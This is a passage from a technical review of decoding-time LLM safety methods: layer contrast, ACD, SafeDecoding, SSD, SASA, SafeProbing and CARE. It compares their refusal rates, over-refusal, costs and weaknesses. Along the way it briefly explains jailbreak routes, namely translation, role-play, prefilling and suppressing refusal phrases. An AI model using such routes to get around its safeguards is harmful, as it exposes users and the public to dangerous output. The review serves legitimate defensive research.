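In a preliminary test on Mistral 7B, the researchers compared different positions for the block of skipped layers, using maths problems in German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Average accuracy was 39.2 per cent when they skipped layers 12 to 15 and 33.9 per cent when they skipped layers 24 to 27. Ordinary decoding scored 33.8 per cent, so skipping the higher block brought almost no benefit.

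The main experiments covered 11 languages, including English, and three more sets of English maths problems. The table gives average percentage accuracy with the random version of layer skipping.

| Model | 11 languages: ordinary, DoLa, skipping | English tests: ordinary, DoLa, skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5, 24.9, 29.2 | 36.9, 36.9, 40.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 10.3, 5.8, 11.8 | 17.1, 10.6, 19.6 |
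| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.6, 14.8, 16.1 | 20.5, 21.8, 23.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5, 37.9, 42.7 | 44.6, 41.3, 45.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.5, 15.7, 17.5 | 24.1, 25.5, 26.0 |

Layer skipping did better than DoLa in every row, but the results don't show that language mismatch was the main problem. Averaged over the five models, DoLa lowered accuracy by 0.8 points across the 11 languages and by 1.4 points on the English tests, while skipping raised it by 2.8 and 2.4 points respectively. Since DoLa lowered accuracy in English too, and skipping helped there almost as much, a more informative contrast may explain much of the improvement.

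These experiments measured reasoning, not safety. If layer contrast strengthened refusals in English but had unpredictable effects in Thai or Swahili, a user could bypass the safeguard by translating the request. A safety test should use the same harmful requests in several languages and identify the layer at which refusals become likely in each.

### Confident errors

*The Alignment Paradox* defined a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Its 24 settings varied the layer, scaling and strength of the contrast in Mistral 7B and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers accepted a setting only if it lost no more than six of each model's 200 correct answers.

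Unlike DoLa, these experiments subtracted a fraction of one fixed layer's logits. The table shows six of the settings, each tested on 200 errors and 200 correct answers.

| Model and layer | Scaling and strength | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 20 of 32 | Normalised, 0.5 | 22 | 16 | +6 |
| Mistral, 30 of 32 | Normalised, 0.5 | 7 | 23 | −16 |
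| Qwen, 24 of 36 | Raw, 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen, 34 of 36 | Normalised, 0.5 | 8 | 89 | −81 |
| Qwen, 35 of 36 | Normalised, 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen, 35 of 36 | Raw, 0.2 | 2 | 198 | −196 |

Layer 20 in Mistral had the largest net gain, but it lost too many correct answers to qualify, so the best acceptable result was +4.

The two tests of layer 35 in Qwen used the same nominal strength. With normalised logits, the model kept all 200 correct answers, but with raw logits it kept only two. The scaling must have caused the drop, so a strength setting means little unless researchers also report how they scaled the logits.

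The collapse also suggests that the test didn't apply DoLa's plausibility cut-off. Qwen's confident correct answers had an average top-token probability of 98.4 per cent, well above the 91 per cent at which the cut-off leaves no alternatives. If the cut-off had been applied, the contrast could hardly have changed 198 of them. The cut-off would also prevent DoLa from correcting most confident errors. Removing it would allow those corrections, but the contrast could then also make confident correct answers wrong.

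A weak baseline can make DoLa look more effective than it is. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, DoLa appeared to remove 8.3 per cent of confident errors while keeping 97.1 per cent of correct answers. Tests on four other models also included ordinary greedy decoding as a control, and it removed some of the errors without any contrast. In Mistral, the control removed 3.7 per cent and DoLa removed 6.2 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.2 and 3.4 per cent, so the contrast added almost nothing.

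### Why intermediate layers may lack the answer

The researchers base their explanation, that intermediate layers know too little about rare facts, on a short calculation. After the subtraction, a wrong token's lead over the right one is

(lead at the final layer) − α × (lead at the intermediate layer),

where α is the strength of the contrast. They put the first term at 3.8 or more in models with full post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The subtraction removes at most about 0.6, because the intermediate layer barely distinguishes between the candidates. The wrong token keeps a lead of about 3.2, or odds of roughly 25 to 1.

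This argument assumes that the model never learned the fact, which is better supported for obscure questions than for familiar ones. On questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia topics, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 42 in Mistral's final prediction. On general trivia questions, the median rank was 6, so the model seems to have retained some knowledge of the answer. Lowering the top token's score may still not bring up the right one, because more than a quarter of Mistral's second- to fifth-ranked tokens were fragments or punctuation of at most two characters.

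These confident errors also emerge about as late as correct answers. DoLa treats late growth in probability as a sign of factual knowledge, so its contrast can favor both. In Mistral, the final choice became the top token and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average for confident errors and layer 27.3 for correct answers. In Qwen, the averages were 35.34 and 35.35.

The hidden states contained some evidence that an answer was wrong. Simple classifiers using hidden states from layers 16 and 24 of Mistral-based models ranked a correct answer above a confident error 75 to 81 per cent of the time. But detecting a likely error doesn't tell you what the correct answer is.

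This distinction makes the result less discouraging for safety. A model doesn't need to recall a rare fact to write "Sorry", which is a familiar way to begin a reply. The more likely obstacle is that the layers detect danger but their next-token predictions don't reflect it, as SafeDepth's results suggest. *The Alignment Paradox* doesn't test this, so its small gains don't show that layer contrast would be equally weak at promoting refusals.

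### Model size and architecture

DoLa made GPT-2 Medium less accurate, but Gera and colleagues' layer contrast, which uses specially trained output heads, made the same model more accurate. The tests used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but how a method gets predictions from a layer may matter as much as the model's size.

Results for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a newer small model, are also evidence against a simple size limit. DoLa raised its GSM8K accuracy from 35.9 to 36.4 per cent, and PruneCD raised it to 39.0. However, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA fell from 73.4 to 57.3 per cent with DoLa and to 66.5 with PruneCD. Both methods still raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, because the model gave informative answers much more often.

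Models of similar size can respond to layer contrast in opposite ways. In Zhu and colleagues' English maths tests, DoLa lowered DeepSeek 7B's average accuracy by 6.5 points and raised Baichuan 2 7B's by 1.3. In *The Alignment Paradox*, subtracting the layer two below the top preserved 99.5 per cent of correct answers in Mistral 7B but only 80.5 per cent in Qwen3 8B. Qwen settles on its final token at a later layer, which may help explain the gap, since its predictions two layers below the top would still differ considerably from its final ones.

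DSCD shows a similar difference in a safety setting, with "safety" layers much deeper in Qwen2 than in Llama 2 and Mistral. Qwen2's gating mechanism can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 and Mistral also have gates in their feed-forward layers. Differences in training data, normalisation or the scale of the hidden states could also matter. An operator can't safely copy a layer number, or even a relative depth, from one model family to another.

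Post-training also matters because it makes models more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five base models with their instruction-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The share of answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 rose from 11 to 25 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 9 to 31 per cent in Qwen3 8B. If the same trend holds for harmful requests, the plausibility cut-off will block the contrast more often in the safety-trained models it is meant to help. The same confidence would also protect more of their refusals from the contrast.

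Zhu and colleagues note that they did not test mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer sends a token through only some of its sub-networks, so two tokens at the same depth can undergo different computations. Their result for a skipped block of layers may not carry over to these models.

### Gains that come from a general shift

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* examines whether contrastive methods stop models from describing objects that aren't in a picture. The three methods it covers compare the model's normal final prediction with one from a disrupted run, so they are closer to LayerCake than to DoLa. One adds noise to the image, another adds a misleading instruction, and the third keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

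In the main test, LLaVA 1.5 7B answered 9,000 questions about whether an object was present, and half of the objects were absent. The noise method made "Yes" more likely in 96.5 per cent of the cases where the model had already wrongly answered "Yes". On average, it raised the log-odds of "Yes" by 3.32 for these false answers and by 3.60 for correct ones. The contrast therefore pushed almost every answer towards "Yes", whether or not the object was there.

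The researchers then replaced the contrast with a constant bonus for "Yes" on every question. Greedy decoding was 85.5 per cent accurate, the best of the three contrastive methods reached 85.9 per cent, and the constant bonus, which used no information about the image, reached 86.9 per cent. The bonus helped because the model answered "Yes" to only 41 per cent of the questions, although the object asked about was present in half of them.

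Descriptions of 500 images showed another source of apparent gains. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image, so lower is better.

| Decoding method | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 |
| Noise contrast with cut-off | 57.2 | 28.8 |
| Cut-off alone, no contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 |

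Greedy decoding did better than the plausibility cut-off alone, which did better than the cut-off with the contrast. Replacing LLaVA's noise contrast with random numbers of similar size also lowered the error rate, from 57.2 to 51.4 per cent.

Some of the evidence does favour the contrast. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, the method that removes image information raised 59 per cent of LLaVA's real objects and lowered 61 per cent of its invented ones. The layer-by-layer analysis also covers only one model. Still, these results show that a benchmark can improve even if the contrast doesn't work as intended.

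### False gains in a safety test

A similar shift in a safety test could make a model refuse more often without making it better at recognising harm. Suppose that layer contrast raises refusals from 70 to 85 on 100 harmful requests, and from 10 to 25 on 100 harmless ones. The safety score and the over-refusal rate both rise by 15 points. Adding a fixed bonus to the model's score for the word "Sorry" might have had the same effect.

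The plausibility cut-off could make the contrast look more effective than it is. If the final layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.92 and "Sure" 0.06, unrestricted sampling will start with "Sure" about six times in 100. The cut-off excludes "Sure", so the model always starts with "Sorry", even with no contrast. In a comparison of unrestricted sampling with layer contrast plus a cut-off, this improvement would look like an effect of the contrast. Testing the cut-off alone would separate the two effects.

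Broken text is harder to detect because it can be mistaken for a successful defence. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, ordinary decoding gives 40 refusals and 60 harmful answers. Layer contrast turns 20 of the harmful answers into garbled text and leaves everything else unchanged. A judge that must choose between "safe" and "harmful" may label the garbled replies safe, which would raise the defence success rate from 40 to 60 per cent even though the number of refusals has not changed.

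The Qwen setting that preserved only two of 200 correct answers might score very well on such a test, but it would be useless for legitimate work. Running it on ordinary factual questions would show the damage.

Milder damage could still leave a reply dangerous, because a user may be able to repair a few garbled words or ask again until a readable answer appears. DSCD had lower fluency on SafeEdit, so it is worth checking how many of its newly "safe" replies were damaged versions of the original harmful ones.

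## How does layer contrast compare with other safeguards applied during generation?

When a model's layers all favour the same harmful reply, subtracting one layer's predictions from another's leaves nothing that favours a refusal. Other safeguards get a signal towards refusal from a second run of the model under a different prompt, a second model that refuses more readily, or a monitor trained on labelled examples. They usually take more preparation or computation than layer contrast, but several produced larger safety gains in their own tests.

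### Contrasting two prompts

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, contrast two predictions from one model. A safeguarding prompt encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt encourages it to answer anything. The method, ACD for short, scores each token as

logit_S − α × logit_A,

where logit_S comes from the safeguarding prompt, logit_A from the adversarial prompt, and α is 0.5 in the main tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, presented the method at the AAAI conference. The results below are from the 2024 version.

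To make the prompts, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. An uncensored Llama 2 responded to each one under a safe prompt, a harmful prompt and no prompt, and ChatGPT labelled the 600 replies as refusals or answers. The researchers then tuned two soft prompts, sequences of input vectors instead of words. The safeguarding prompt was tuned to make refusals of harmful instructions more probable and harmful answers less probable, and the adversarial prompt to do the reverse. The researchers also tuned both to preserve normal replies to the harmless instructions. The tuning took less than three minutes per model.

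With ACD, the odds of a harmful token against a safe one become

(odds under the safeguarding prompt) / (odds under the adversarial prompt)^α.

Suppose the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are 2 to 1 at every upper layer, so layer contrast has no difference to amplify. If the odds stay at 2 to 1 under the safeguarding prompt but rise to 9 to 1 under the adversarial one, ACD divides 2 by √9, which gives odds of 2 to 3, and the model refuses. The prompts affect the computation in every layer, so they can create a difference that isn't present in a single run.

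ACD still fails if neither prompt changes the odds that the model complies. If those odds are 4 to 1 in favour under both prompts, ACD reduces them to 2 to 1, and the model complies. This could happen when the model doesn't detect that the request is harmful.

Across seven models and five sets of 100 harmful requests, ChatGPT classified 71.4 per cent of replies as harmless with a handwritten safety prompt and 92.4 per cent with adversarial contrastive decoding (ACD). Contrastive decoding with handwritten prompts reached about 85 per cent. The gains were largest in models with little safety training. The harmless share rose from 50.4 to 92.2 per cent for the uncensored Llama 2, but only from 92.4 to 97.2 per cent for Mistral 7B Instruct.

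On DangerousQA, ACD raised the harmless rate from 61.4 to 95.9 per cent, while DSCD's average gain under GPT-4o was close to zero. This is only a rough comparison because the models and judges differed.

Without its safeguarding prompt, ACD worked poorly on two uncensored models. When the researchers subtracted the adversarial prediction from one made with no system prompt, only 10 to 23 per cent of replies were harmless. Layer contrast similarly subtracts a supposedly less safe prediction from an ordinary one, and the result suggests that such subtraction does little for a model with no tendency to refuse. But when the researchers kept the safeguarding prompt and subtracted a prediction made with no system prompt, 97 to 98 per cent of the uncensored Llama 3's replies were harmless, almost as many as with full ACD.

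ACD also helped against jailbreaks. With Mistral 7B Instruct, it raised the share of harmless replies from 21 to 75 per cent under a role-play attack, and from 44 to 96 per cent under an attack that tells the model not to use the usual refusal phrases.

The method processes a second input at every step, which roughly doubles the computation during generation. Usefulness changed little on average. Across three models, the share of replies that beat those of an older OpenAI model fell by 2 points, although for Guanaco 7B it fell from 92 to 85 per cent. These tests used ordinary instructions and factual questions, which seldom reveal over-refusal. The safety scores are broken down by dataset, not by misuse category.

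### Contrasting two models

SafeDecoding, a method from 2024, gets its signal from a copy of the model with extra safety training. As *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* describes it, the method first takes the most probable tokens from each model and keeps those on both lists, lengthening the lists until they share enough candidates. It then scores each candidate x as

P_original(x) + α × (P_expert(x) − P_original(x)),

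where the expert is the safety-trained copy and α sets its influence. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70 and "Sorry" 0.10, while the expert gives them 0.05 and 0.90. With α at 0.5, "Sure" scores 0.375 and "Sorry" 0.50, so the model refuses. The expert supplies the refusal directly, so it doesn't matter whether the original model's layers agree.

SafeDecoding applies this rule only to the first few tokens and then returns to ordinary decoding. On Llama 2 it protected better than DSCD against one automated attack, but it can be much weaker on other models. When Zhao and colleagues tested it against seven kinds of jailbreak, it raised the average defence success rate only from 31.0 to 32.7 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.3 to 19.3 per cent on Mistral 7B. Against one of the seven, it lowered Qwen's rate from 93.8 to 67.5 per cent. The SafeDecoding project offered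 no experts for these two models, so the researchers trained their own, and better-trained experts might have given more protection.

Because the method stops after a few tokens, it is also vulnerable to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful reply and the model continues it. Layer contrast would probably work poorly against these attacks too, because safety training changes a model's later predictions much less than its first ones.

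Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) uses a small expert model trained to return to a safe response after a harmful start. The researchers used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to protect models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

SSD uses the same scoring formula as SafeDecoding, with a small expert in place of the safety-trained copy. For every seven tokens, it measures the share of the expert's drafts that the combined prediction accepted. On ordinary requests the two models tend to agree, so SSD considers only tokens that both rank highly and gives the expert a weight of 0.3. If no shared token is among the large model's top few choices, it uses the large model's list. A low share suggests a jailbreak, so SSD then considers the top tokens of either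 model and raises the expert's weight to 0.8.

When SSD admits tokens from either list, it can choose a safe token that the large model rates as very unlikely, which layer contrast cannot do. Suppose the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and "Sorry" 0.001. Layer contrast's plausibility cut-off would exclude "Sorry", leaving no safe choice. If the small expert gives the two words probabilities of 0.02 and 0.90, SSD's scores at a weight of 0.8 are about 0.21 for "Sure" and 0.72 for "Sorry".

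The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. In the prefilling attack, the first 20 tokens of each reply were harmful. The last row gives the results when the large model itself received the training given to TinyLlama.

| Safeguard | Successful prefilling attacks (%) | Refusals of harmless XSTest requests (%) | GSM8K score | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 20.0 | 15.9 | × 1.00 |
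| SafeDecoding | 34.6 | 28.4 | 14.6 | × 1.03 |
| SSD | 5.8 | 20.8 | 13.7 | × 0.89 |
| Training the large model | 4.5 | 29.6 | 11.6 | × 1.00 |

SSD nearly matched the retrained model on safety with far fewer unnecessary refusals, and it made generation faster. On Vicuna 7B, a model with weaker safety training, 10.3 per cent of attacks succeeded with SSD, compared with 26.7 per cent with retraining. But SSD did slightly worse than SafeDecoding against other jailbreaks on Vicuna, possibly because TinyLlama's conversational style differs from Vicuna's.

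The small expert can also weaken the large model's reasoning. Llama 2 13B's GSM8K score fell from 32.3 to 26.5 with SSD. Ratings on the general instructions tested fell by less than 4 per cent, so the researchers' description of usefulness as largely intact fits those results better.

Both methods need safety examples to train the expert, and SSD also needs a small model with the same vocabulary as the large one. The published scores are broken down by attack and dataset, but not by misuse category.

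### Reading signs of harm instead of subtracting predictions

A hidden state can contain evidence of harm that doesn't affect the next-token odds. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, use labelled examples to find it. Their method, SASA, passes each example through the language model and takes the hidden state of the last token. It then computes the average state for non-toxic text, μ₁, the average for toxic text, μ₂, and their shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the states vary around those averages. From these it derives a linear boundary with

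w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

A candidate token's margin is wᵀ(g − b)/‖w‖, where g is the hidden state that would follow the token. The margin is positive if the text would be on the non-toxic side of the boundary and negative if it would be on the toxic side. SASA converts the candidates' margins into shares that add up to one, multiplies each share by a strength β, and adds the result to the token's logit.

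For example, if a mild word has a share of 0.30 and an insult 0.10, β = 10 adds 3 to the mild word's logit and 1 to the insult's. That multiplies the odds of the mild word against the insult by e², or about 7.4. In one example from the SASA paper, a hostile message ends with "I wish you", and SASA cut the probability of "die" as the next word from 0.03 to 0.003.

SASA was trained on a public set of about 2 million online comments, 597,754 of which counted as toxic. Ko and colleagues tested it on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, generating 25 short continuations for each. Llama 2 7B produced at least one toxic continuation for 97.4 per cent of the prompts without SASA and 44.7 per cent with it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved more, from 89.2 to 17.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the hidden states more informative about toxicity.

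The text became somewhat less natural. The perplexity of Llama 2's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a larger model, rose from 5.28 to 7.20. Decoding time rose from 2.9 to 3.1 hours, and memory use from 15.5 to 17.3 gigabytes.

These tests measured toxicity with an automatic scoring service, and the main results don't separate insults from threats or other kinds of toxic language. SASA's classifier learned only to tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones, so there is little reason to expect it to detect a polite fraudulent email or malware instructions. It works best on cases like those DSCD handles best, where the harm is in the words themselves.

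SafeProbing, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2026, covers a wider range of harm. It tests whether the model would describe its own text as wrong. At random points in a reply, the program adds "Note that this is" to a hidden copy of the text and calculates the average negative log-probability per token of "illegal and unethical" as the next words. If this score is below 2.0, meaning a geometric mean probability above about 13.5 per cent per token, the program stops the reply and replaces it with a fixed refusal.

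This check can work even if every layer favours the next harmful word, because it tests a different continuation. In one example, as the model wrote a guide to identity theft, the score was 4.37 after the harmless opening, fell to 0.16 after a list of methods, and rose to 5.29 at the end, where the model had added a paragraph about prevention. Checking only the finished reply would have missed the harm.

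The method works on an unmodified model but performs better with a little training. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on 600 labelled replies from a safety dataset, 300 harmless examples and 100 ordinary instructions. The copy does the checking and the original model writes the reply. On the seven jailbreaks that largely defeated SafeDecoding, the method's average defence success rate was 95.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 98.2 per cent for Mistral.

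SafeProbing didn't change Qwen's or Mistral's score on maths problems, but it wrongly refused 18 harmless XSTest requests on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. Checking at 20 per cent of the steps made generation take 1.48 times as long. Checking at 5 per cent made it take 1.12 times as long and kept most of the benefit. Against one automated attack on Qwen, the defence succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when checking at 20 per cent of the steps and 93.1 per cent of the time when checking at 5 per cent.

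Results for other models varied more. With one attack that disguises the harmful request, the rate was 75 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, 69 per cent on Qwen3 8B and 61 per cent on GLM-4 9B. The results are again broken down by attack, not by kind of harm. This gap matters because the wording of the test phrase may suit some kinds of harm better than others. Disinformation and bad medical advice are often legal, so a model might give "illegal and unethical" a low probability after them. On text from one jailbreak, the average score was 0.58 for that phrase but 2.28 for "against the law", a score that would usually not have triggered a refusal.

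### The cost of intervening all the time

Layer contrast normally applies to every token of every reply, including harmless ones. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the downsides this can have, using a two-model contrast. They took the logits of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and subtracted α times the logits of an uncensored version with a harmful system prompt. They applied the contrast throughout each reply and raised α from 0 to 1.

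Constant contrast at full strength reduced the share of harmful replies from 12.28 to 6.55 per cent. But it also reduced the quality score for replies that needed no intervention from 64.5 to nearly zero. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which a GPT-4o judge preferred the reply to one from GPT-4o itself.

An uncensored model has learned most of the same language patterns as the safe model, so subtracting its predictions at full strength (α = 1) removes much of what makes a reply coherent. At this setting, the formula ranks tokens by the ratio of two probabilities, as DoLa does, but the published version has no plausibility cut-off. Implausible tokens may therefore account for part of the loss of coherence. Layer contrast with a cut-off should harm coherence less, and DSCD's smaller losses in fluency are consistent with that.

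Hu and colleagues argue for intervening only after a separate guard model has detected harm. Their method, CARE, withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user while the guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, CARE deletes the 40 withheld tokens, restores the model to its earlier state and generates replacements with an intervention. It can repeat this up to five times.

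The next table compares constant contrast with interventions after detection, using the same model.

| Method | Harmful replies (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast at every token, α = 1 | 6.55 | 0.01 |
| Rollback and ordinary resampling | 10.06 | 58.34 |
| Rollback and contrast, α = 1 | 4.57 | 49.63 |
| Rollback and self-criticism | 4.53 | 55.95 |

Limiting the contrast to flagged passages preserved most of the quality and reduced harm further. The self-criticism option, in which the model writes a short statement beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized", did slightly better. The statement becomes part of the reply and guides what follows. Users waited for about 57 tokens on average with this option. A longer buffer improved safety, with about 1 per cent of replies harmful at a wait of 120 tokens, but quality gradually fell.

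The case for selective intervention is strongest when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests lead to harmful replies, and the guard catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless replies. Constant contrast alters up to 1,000 replies, while CARE alters 28. However, CARE does not intervene in the two harmful replies that the guard misses. Mariaccia and colleagues found with BELLS that detectors miss some categories of misuse far more often than others, so a system that relies on a guard can protect less well against those categories.

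### Current evidence on trade-offs

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 safeguards on six openly available models. None of them contrasts predictions or uses hidden states to choose tokens, so the study is relevant to layer contrast only by analogy. But it shows how often a safeguard that does well on one measure does badly on another.

Self-Defend, which has the model examine the request before answering, let the fewest unsafe requests through on five of the six models. On Mistral, it cut the share let through from 28 to 1 per cent. But it made Gemma 2 9B fully refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Self-Paraphrase, which rewords the request, seldom caused refusals of harmless requests, but it raised the share of unsafe requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 7.5 to 31.5 per cent. Rewording can evidently remove the cues that would have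 led the model to refuse, while leaving the request harmful.

The results also varied between models. PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety first, cut the share of unsafe requests answered from 18.1 to 7.5 per cent on a DeepSeek model but raised it from 7.5 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. DSCD and DoLa also lowered the share on some models and raised it on others, but the changes were smaller.

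Some of the small differences must be noise. Llama Guard can only block finished replies, so it can't make a model answer more unsafe requests. Yet the share that DeepSeek answered was 20.1 per cent with Llama Guard and 18.1 per cent without it, probably because the replies or the judge's labels differed between runs. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 200 prompts, which would give each a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. Most of the changes in refusals that Si and colleagues reported with DoLa were smaller than that.

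Zhang and colleagues also found that methods with several rounds of processing needed the most computation. SmoothLLM, which has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt, was one of the most demanding, yet the share of unsafe requests that the model answered fell by only half a percentage point on Llama and 4 points on Qwen2 7B.

### Layer contrast beside the alternatives

The next table leaves out safety scores, because the tests used different models, prompts and judges.

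| Safeguard | Source of the safety signal | Access needed | Added cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer contrast | A shift towards safety between two layers | Hidden states and output head | 1 to 8% more time in DoLa's first tests, up to 56% in later ones | No useful signal if the layers agree |
| ACD | Two opposed prompts | Input vectors and logits | A second input per step and minutes of tuning | Fails if neither prompt changes the odds |
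| SafeDecoding | A safety-trained copy | Weights for training and both models' probabilities | 2 to 7% more time and a second model | Little protection after the first few tokens |
| SSD | A small safety-trained model | Both models' probabilities and a shared vocabulary | 8 to 29% less time, but a small model to train | Can weaken reasoning |
| SASA | A toxicity classifier | Last hidden state and logits | 7% more time on Llama 2, 38% on GPT-2 Large | Trained to detect only toxic language |
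| SafeProbing | The probability of a warning phrase | Token probabilities and, ideally, a tuned copy | 12 to 48% more time | Depends on the wording of the phrase |
| CARE | A guard model | Control of the output and the model's saved state | Guard checks and a wait of about 57 tokens | Doesn't act on harm that the guard misses |

Layer contrast needs neither labelled data nor a second model, so it is easy to add to another safeguard. It may be most promising as the intervention that follows detection in a system like CARE. An earlier layer of the same model would replace the uncensored model, saving the memory and computation needed to run that model. Layer contrast would risk damaging only flagged passages, and the guard could check the new text before the user saw it.

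The contrast would probably work best there when the guard flags a reply within the first 40 tokens. The program could then delete the reply and start again, applying the contrast at the opening, where safety training has changed the predictions most. If the guard flags the reply later, the user has already seen the start of it. The model must then continue from that text, and the layers may assign similar probabilities to stopping.

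Layer contrast could also run on a model already fine-tuned for safety. DSCD's gain on Qwen2 after fine-tuning was one of its more reliable results. For offensive language, an operator could try combining layer contrast with a classifier such as SASA's, which would provide a signal even when the layers all predict an insult.

Combinations of layer contrast with another safeguard should be judged by how much they improve on simpler steps. In CARE, deleting the flagged text and sampling again, with no contrast, cut harmful replies from 12.28 to 10.06 per cent. Adding layer contrast at that stage would have to bring the rate below 10.06 per cent without lowering the quality score much from 58.34.
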